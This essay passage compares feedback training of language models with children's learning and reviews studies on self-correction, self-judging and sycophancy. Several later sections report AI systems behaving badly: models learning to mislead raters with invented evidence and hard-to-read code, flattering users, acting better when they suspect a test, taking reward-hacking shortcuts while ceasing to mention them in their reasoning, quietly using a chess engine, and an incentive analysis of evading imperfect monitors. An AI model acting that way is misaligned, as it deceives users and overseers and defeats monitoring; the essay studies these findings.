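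Belland, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, combined 97 results from 35 studies of computer-based help in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Students gained more when the software added or withdrew help according to their performance than when it withdrew help on a fixed timetable. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* (2015) found that even software that never withdrew its help did better than software that withdrew it on a fixed timetable. Whether and how the software withdrew help accounted for 30% of the variation in results.

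The same research group then published a much larger analysis, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), with 333 results from 144 experimental studies. The average effect was 0.46 standard deviations, which would put a typical student who had the help ahead of about 68% of those who didn't. But the effect was no different when the help changed over time, whatever rule governed the change.

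The larger analysis should count for more, especially since the 2014 one was an early report from the same project. It doesn't prove that fading is useless, because the studies with fading also differed from the others in subject, age group and much else, which could hide a real effect. Still, the lack of fading in RLHF is poor evidence that a model learns less from RLHF.

Constant help can work very badly in experiments on models. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* describes a simulation in which a model always saw the full solution during training. The model learned to copy the answer from the solution, so when the researchers removed the solution, its accuracy on hard problems was about 1%, no better than chance. The adaptive method reached 99.5%.

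AutoScaffold's advice gives away less of the answer because it describes strategies. A student that got this advice on every household task during training later succeeded 86.0% of the time without it. This was about the same as a student trained without advice (86.7%) and well below one that got advice on at most half of its practice (93.9%).

These results don't show that help has to decline gradually. The successful student also practiced plenty without advice from the start, and the mathematics student received partial solutions throughout. For a model, mixing helped and unhelped practice may produce most of the benefit that people attribute to fading. An experiment could test this by giving two copies of a model the same total amount of help, spread evenly for one and concentrated at the start for the other.

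### Models that judge their own answers

To regulate itself, a learner must take over judging its own work, whether or not it still gets hints. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this with Meta's Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

The researchers first fine-tuned the base model on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contained a short justification and a score out of five, both written by a model, and the researchers kept only those whose scores matched people's ranking of the answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored them itself. The researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest, then had the new version repeat the process.

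| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human answers only | 65.1% | – |
| With judging examples added | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| After one round of judging itself | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% |

The model became a better judge of answers without further training in judging. But training on examples based on human rankings had raised its agreement with human rankings by 13.6 points, while the two rounds on its own added only 3.0. Its answers more than doubled in length over those two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the higher win rate. They expected the improvement to level off eventually.

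In this case the judging moved to the learner all at once rather than gradually. The first stage used only human labels, and the later stages used none. Some outside help remained, with another model, Llama 2-Chat, writing the new requests and Claude 2 comparing successive versions to decide when each round should stop.

A model that trains on its own verdicts can drift if nothing corrects them. *Kimi K2* describes a way to prevent this. The model learns to judge from human preference data, then ranks its own answers in pairs using three sets of written criteria. One sets out the developers' basic values, another is meant to stop the model from exploiting its own judge, and people write the third for particular kinds of request. The developers keep updating the judge with fresh attempts at tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so that its standards, unlike those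 of a frozen preference model, can keep up with the improving policy.

This gives the learner much of the judge's job, but the evidence for checking its judgements comes from outside and covers only some tasks. An answer key can reveal errors in the critic's judgement of a calculation but not of a poem, so the method depends on better judgement in mathematics carrying over to questions of taste.

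*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a planned transfer. Its model writes mathematical proofs, which a program can't mark by comparing final answers. Mathematicians first scored sample proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for mostly sound and 0 for badly flawed, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict those scores. But a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. With its feedback, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

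When the researchers asked a proof-writing model to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. So they rewarded honest assessment as well as good proofs:

$$R = 0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of its written criticism, which is assumed to be 1 in the table.

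| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model gets some reward for reporting that its proof has failed, but none for presenting the failed proof as correct. Its best strategy is to find and repair any faults before finishing, which is what a tutor would want.

The project also used fewer human labels over time. At first, mathematicians labelled new proofs with help from the verifier's criticisms. Later, the verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. In the last two rounds, this automatic process replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with the experts'.

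The final model both wrote and checked its proofs. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. On harder problems that it couldn't finish, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs. Responsibility for checking proofs had therefore moved from mathematicians to a verifier, and then to the model that wrote them.

### An independent learner or a joint system?

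Pea would ask what happens when someone removes the outside help. In many of these methods, something other than the policy still judges its answers in the last round, so by that test the learner and judge form a joint system during training.

| Method | Who took over from people | What still comes from outside in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | A preference model | The preference model's scores |
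| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o and a preference model | Labels fixed before the policy's training |
| Hints that fade | The learner, for finding answers | An answer key or a grader |
| Yuan and colleagues | The learner, for judging answers | Requests, and a model that decides when to stop |
| *Kimi K2* | The learner, for ranking answers | Written criteria and checkable tasks |
| Shao and colleagues | A verifier, then the learner | The verifier's scores |

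*Distributed Cognition as a Lens to Understand the Effects of Scaffolds* treats transfer of responsibility as the goal of scaffolding and fading as only one way to promote it. A learner could therefore take over more of the work even if the support never ends. For example, Shao and colleagues' proof-writing model learned to check its own proofs even though a verifier graded them throughout training.

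Depending on outside evidence also differs from depending on a tutor. A woman who does her own accounts still checks her bank statement, but the bank isn't teaching her arithmetic. An answer key in mathematics is like the statement, because it provides a fact that skill at self-criticism can't replace. Criteria that staff write for a particular kind of request are more like a tutor's notes. *Kimi K2* uses both, so its critic looks more independent in mathematics than in conversation.

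To apply Pea's test properly, developers could continue training *Kimi K2* without the written criteria and check whether the critic's judgments still matched people's. They could then restore the criteria and remove the checkable tasks. If agreement fell without the criteria, the model would still depend on them. If it fell only without the checkable tasks, the model would need evidence, as adults do. Removing support may be risky, because Xu and colleagues' preference model learned nothing more about what people wanted during the rounds without human labels.

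### Should oversight fade at all?

A mother hopes her daughter will eventually manage without her, but an AI developer may not want the same for a model. Constitutional AI, for example, was never intended to end human supervision. On this view, permanent feedback does not mean that the teaching has failed.

There are good reasons to keep an outside check on a model's judgement. Shao and colleagues' model called its flawed proofs correct until it was trained not to, and Yuan and colleagues' model wrote longer and longer answers when it trained on its own judgements. A model trained this way can carry a mistake from one round into the next, while an outside judge might notice it. So a developer who can't yet tell whether a model's judgement is sound would be unwise to withdraw the check just because tutors gradually withdraw their support.

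The argument supports permanent oversight, but it doesn't make feedback training more like scaffolding, because overseeing a model is different from teaching it to work alone. Help can still fade under permanent oversight, as when a mother stops helping with homework but still reads the school report. Zhou and colleagues do something similar when they remove the checklist from the prompt but let the grader keep it, and developers could have people do that grading.

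Whether the lack of fading is a merit depends on how much overseeing people do. In Xu and colleagues' method, people see 6–7% of the comparisons, mostly chosen by a machine because GPT-4o and the preference model disagreed. If both models favoured long answers, they would agree about those pairs, and people would check few of them, because the sample taken from pairs where the models agree is less than 0.1% of the data. A falling share of human labels can therefore weaken oversight without making the policy any less dependent on a judge.

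## What remains in the model when the feedback stops

Once a model is in use, the preference model no longer scores its answers, so whatever the model learned from its regulators must already be in its weights. The strongest version of the comparison with children is that the model has taken over the regulators' work, finding and fixing its own faults by their standard. That claim is wrong if the model doesn't check its work at all, or checks it by some other standard.

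### What three trainees took from their editor

Suppose an editor at a local newspaper spends a year correcting three trainee reporters and then retires.

- Priya writes cleaner copy than she used to but never rereads it. She has *better answers with no self-checking*.
- Tom rereads a story and fixes it if the new editor tells him to check it. This is *self-checking on request*.
- Ruth rereads every story before she sends it in, and corrects what she finds. This is *unprompted self-checking*.

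A correct answer doesn't show whether a model checks its own work, because a model that doesn't check can also get the answer right. To find out, researchers can write a mistake into the start of the model's answer, let it continue, and see whether it corrects the mistake.

| What training left behind | Planted error, no instruction | Planted error, with a request to check |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers with no self-checking | Stays | Stays |
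| Self-checking on request | Stays | Fixed |
| Unprompted self-checking | Fixed | Fixed |

The test also needs drafts without errors, since a model that changes everything would fix many errors. The check also has to affect the answer. Ruth might skim the page out of habit and submit the story with the wrong date still in it. Researchers can test for this in a model by deleting or altering the written check and seeing whether the final answer changes.

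Even a model that passes may not have learned its standard from people. R1-Zero, for example, learned to recheck its algebra when only a program marked its answers.

### In 2023, a second look made answers worse

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right.

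| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

All three models had been trained with human feedback. This training left them with good first answers, but they couldn't reliably check their reasoning even when asked.

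Earlier studies had reported success with self-correction because they used an answer key to stop the model from changing answers that were already right. With the key, GPT-4's score in school mathematics rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its mathematics answers, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

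Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning. They also suspected that asking the models to review their answers pushed them towards different ones. That would explain the sharp drop in accuracy on common-sense questions, where the wrong options often look relevant.

Huang and colleagues found another problem in a writing task with fixed requirements. Self-correction had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the request for feedback described the requirements more fully than the original request had. When they put the full requirements in the first request, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. The same problem could arise in principle-based self-critique. If a revision improves after the model reads a principle, the model may have learned from it what the developer wanted without judging its own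 draft.

### Rewarding the second attempt

A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that training could reverse the result. Their 2024 paper, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called SCoRe. They first tried fine-tuning models on examples of successful corrections, but those models tended to give their best answer first and then barely change it.

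In SCoRe, the model answers a problem, reads a request to fix any error there might be, and answers again. An answer key marks both attempts, and the second earns a bonus for improving on the first:

$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the marks for the two attempts, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If $\alpha$ is 2, a second attempt that corrects a wrong answer scores 1 + 2 = 3. One that repeats a right answer scores 1, and one that changes a right answer to a wrong one scores 0 − 2 = −2. An earlier training stage keeps the first attempts close to the original model's, so that training doesn't focus only on improving them.

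Before this training, a Gemini model's second answers to competition mathematics problems were about 11 percentage points less accurate than its first answers, and afterwards they were about 4 points more accurate. The model had learned, through training against an answer key, to check its mathematics when asked. Practice at correcting mistakes, rather than more ratings of finished answers, overcame the failures of 2023, so those failures were not a fixed limit of language models.

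### The same mistake, from a user and from the model

A model might leave its own mistake uncorrected because it doesn't know better, or because nothing prompts it to use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. When a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, the model explains that it is 2. But when the researcher writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply and lets it continue, the model ends the reply there without correcting the error.

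The measure compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each case:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{own error})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{user's error})}$$

A model that recovers from 60% of the errors attributed to a user but only 15% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in mathematics problems, some taken from solutions that models had written.

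These models could already correct someone else's mistake, but they failed to apply the same correction to their own. This result is striking for the comparison with children because Janet's law is about this step.

The headline figure depends on planted errors, though. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these when they were presented as a user's mistakes. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest. So the blind spot is real, but it probably accounts for a modest share of the errors that users see.

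Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, and counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several public collections of them. The typical example contained none of these words in the collections meant for ordinary chatbots, but 170 in OpenThoughts3, a collection of solutions written by a reasoning model. People favour polished work, both when they write demonstrations and when they compare answers. Model-written demonstrations often inherit this polish because the models that wrote them learned from people.

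To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included mistakes and repairs. This reduced the model's blind spot by 76% on average, and from 97% to 35% in school mathematics. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of repairing mistakes. That looks a little like the broader self-regulation that the tutoring experiments on children never measured.

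The experiment shows that examples of repair can close most of the gap. It is weaker evidence that polished demonstrations caused the gap, because much pretraining text is also finished work. Comparing the same model before and after it was trained on the demonstrations would settle whether they did.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the model already had the ability to correct the error. But every item in the benchmark contains a mistake, so these scores can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, as the review requests did in 2023.

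Tsui then looked inside two small models for what was holding the corrections back. He recorded their internal activity at the end of an error, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's reply. The average difference between the two gives a direction in the model's internal representation. Pushing the activity towards the "user's message" end while the model processed its own error made it correct more of its errors, while a push of the same size in a random direction generally didn't. The word "Wait" barely moved the activity along this direction, so it must work in some other way. On this account, a model needs both the relevant knowledge and a trigger for using it to correct its own mistake, and how the model internally represents the source of the mistake affects whether it uses that knowledge.

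### Reasoning models do check unprompted

In Tsui's tests, models trained to reason at length before answering had only a small blind spot. It was sometimes negative, meaning they recovered from their own errors slightly more often than from a user's. Training one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 600,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 cut its blind spot in school mathematics from 69% to −3%.

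Qwen3-14B can run with or without written reasoning. It recovered from 84% of its own planted errors with reasoning, but only 12% without it. Adding "Wait" in the mode without reasoning raised the rate to 87%. Both modes use the same weights, so the difference lies in whether the format of the conversation triggers the model's self-checking.

Later work also suggests that these models really do check their reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' reasoning partway through. The models mostly recovered, although the changes made their reasoning much less efficient, and their performance still depended on the style of the text. A reasoning model can therefore recover from a bad step that someone else inserted, which is close to the case of the trainee's wrong date.

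Some models check their own work unprompted, at least on tasks with right and wrong answers. They learned to do this from automatic rewards and from examples written by other reasoning models. Ordinary human feedback contributed little and, if Tsui is right about polished demonstrations, may have held the habit back. Similarly, a child who was shown only finished puzzles, and never saw a piece tried in the wrong gap, would have nothing to repeat to herself when she got stuck.

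### Learning what the rater approves of

A model can also learn something its raters never meant to teach, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined the human comparisons that developers use for training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and preference models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

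Since the training data records only which answer the raters picked, agreement can earn rewards whether or not anyone believes it should.

This may be another reason for the failures of 2023. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that merely challenging a model's answer lowered its accuracy. A mother who asks "Are you sure?" wants her daughter to look at the puzzle again. A model may instead treat the question as a sign that the user is unhappy, and change its answer to please them. The change would look like self-correction to anyone who saw only cases where the first answer was wrong.

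In their 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge models' answers to programming problems and questions about long passages. People had between three and ten minutes per answer, which made errors easy to miss. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers weren't right any more often.

The difference came from people accepting more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they judged correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to support a wrong answer with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests a reviewer was likely to try.

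The evaluators wanted correct answers, but the models became better at getting their approval. The gap between approval and correctness depends on how well the evaluators can check answers, so Wen and colleagues' tight time limits made it larger than it would be with patient experts. Even so, experienced reviewers with far more time missed many of the bugs that CriticGPT caught.

The problem also affected ordinary users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the signal that had limited sycophancy.

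Musat and colleagues, who warned that a flattering partner produces a poor inner critic, propose rewarding models for detecting and repairing misunderstandings instead of for reaching agreement, and training them on the repairs in real conversation. They cite research that found such repairs about every 84 seconds when people talk. Developers' training examples leave most of this out. In Tsui's count, the typical chatbot demonstration contained no sign of a correction.

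The evidence on sycophancy is consistent with the warning but doesn't confirm it. Wen and colleagues measured how models argued with people, and a model that defends a wrong answer to someone else might still find the fault when asked to criticise its own answer. To test self-criticism, researchers could have a model criticise its own wrong answers before and after RLHF. They could also plant errors in its drafts, some that raters would notice and some that they would miss. A model that had adopted the raters' standard would try to fix both kinds, while one that had learned only what raters approve of would fix only the errors they would notice. The two models would look equally conscientious in a test that planted only obvious errors.

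### Rules that a model recalls for itself

OpenAI's deliberative alignment is the closest case so far to a model that has internalised a principle. The method, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described in a December 2024 paper of that name, trains a reasoning model to recall the company's written safety rules and apply them before it answers.

Suppose a user asks, in a simple cipher, how to take payments that the police can't trace. The developers give a model the request together with the relevant rules. The model decodes the message, works out in writing which rule applies, and refuses. Another model, which also has the rules, checks whether the reasoning and the answer follow them. The developers keep the good examples, remove the rules from the prompts, and fine-tune the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so it has to supply the rules itself.

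In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules scores the model's answers. The judge doesn't see the written reasoning at this point, because the researchers didn't want to reward reasoning for looking good. No person has to write or label an answer for the safety training.

Deliberative alignment shares several features with Vygotsky's account. The words begin outside the learner, in a text that people wrote. After the developers remove the text, the model still produces its content unprompted while deciding what to do. Constitutional AI trained its model only on the revised answers, whereas deliberative alignment also trains on the reasoning behind the answers. The rules are a formative source because they supply the content of the model's reasoning about its own conduct.

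But the people behind that source wrote the rules and never saw the model's attempt, and raters supplied neither the wording nor the judgements. The model also mostly applies its rules before answering, as Dromedary does with its private notes, so deliberative alignment is better evidence of self-guidance than of criticising a finished draft.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, later examined whether such training holds up in unfamiliar situations. They taught models a short set of rules against acting covertly, such as secretly withholding information. In a wide range of tests, OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. However, the trained model more often remarked in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found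 that such remarks made covert action less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects it is being tested.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training could produce that pattern. He considers an agent that earns a reward for finishing a task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays, on average, when

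$$g > q \times c$$

where $g$ is the extra reward from breaking it, $q$ is the chance of being caught and $c$ is the penalty. If a violation brings 5 extra points and the penalty is 20, it pays when the monitor catches 20% of violations (5 against 4) but not when it catches 30% (5 against 6). More training can then make things worse, because an agent that gets better at evading the monitor lowers $q$.

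Baum argues that under such rewards, an agent can come to treat a safety rule as an obstacle to get around rather than as evidence of what people want. It may still explain the rule when asked, and follow it in situations that resemble alignment training, even though the rule doesn't govern its behaviour more generally. This is an analysis of incentives, so it shows what training can favour, not what any particular model has learned.

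Sometimes a model breaks a rule because the rule's wording is loose. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a chess game against a strong program would test "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and didn't mention this in its final answer. When Hoang added that "your own ability" meant what the model could work out by its own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

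Hoang blames the ambiguous original wording, which is fair to a model trained to use tools. Still, a person who had adopted the tester's standard would probably have guessed that the engine was off limits, or at least mentioned it. Astra applied the standard only after someone had spelled it out, so this case is closer to Tom's than to Ruth's. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier models.

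### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

The judge in deliberative alignment doesn't see the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows why that precaution matters, using a training run at Google to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures concern shortcuts, or ways of getting the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

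Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. About 11 of the first 100 went unmentioned, compared with about 46 of the 126. The number that the model did mention fell only from 89 to 80, so much of the 61% drop must have come from the model saying less about shortcuts that it still acknowledged. (The features are signs of shortcuts and not a direct count, so these figures are rough.)

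Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

The girl who wants a biscuit before dinner might react in a similar way. If her father scolds her whenever she says "I'm having one anyway", she may stop having one or just stop saying so, and he can't tell which from the next room. Because he scolds her for what she says, she learns not to say it aloud, even if he hoped she would learn not to take the biscuit.

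The comparison is limited because the girl knows she is hiding something and can decide to do it. Training made certain words less likely to appear in the model's reasoning, but Google's figures don't show that the model intended to conceal anything. One small run also can't show that the effect is general. According to *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes written reasoning a worse guide to what a model is doing.

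Falling silent can also be a sign of progress, as when a child's private speech gives way to inner speech. Something similar may be happening in models that can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor both at completing tasks with no written reasoning and at controlling what it writes when it does reason.

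These two abilities both leave less text to read, but they differ in what the learner does. A child who has mastered a puzzle puts the pieces in the right places without talking. In Google's run, the model took the shortcuts more often as it talked about them less, so it had not outgrown the need to talk about them.
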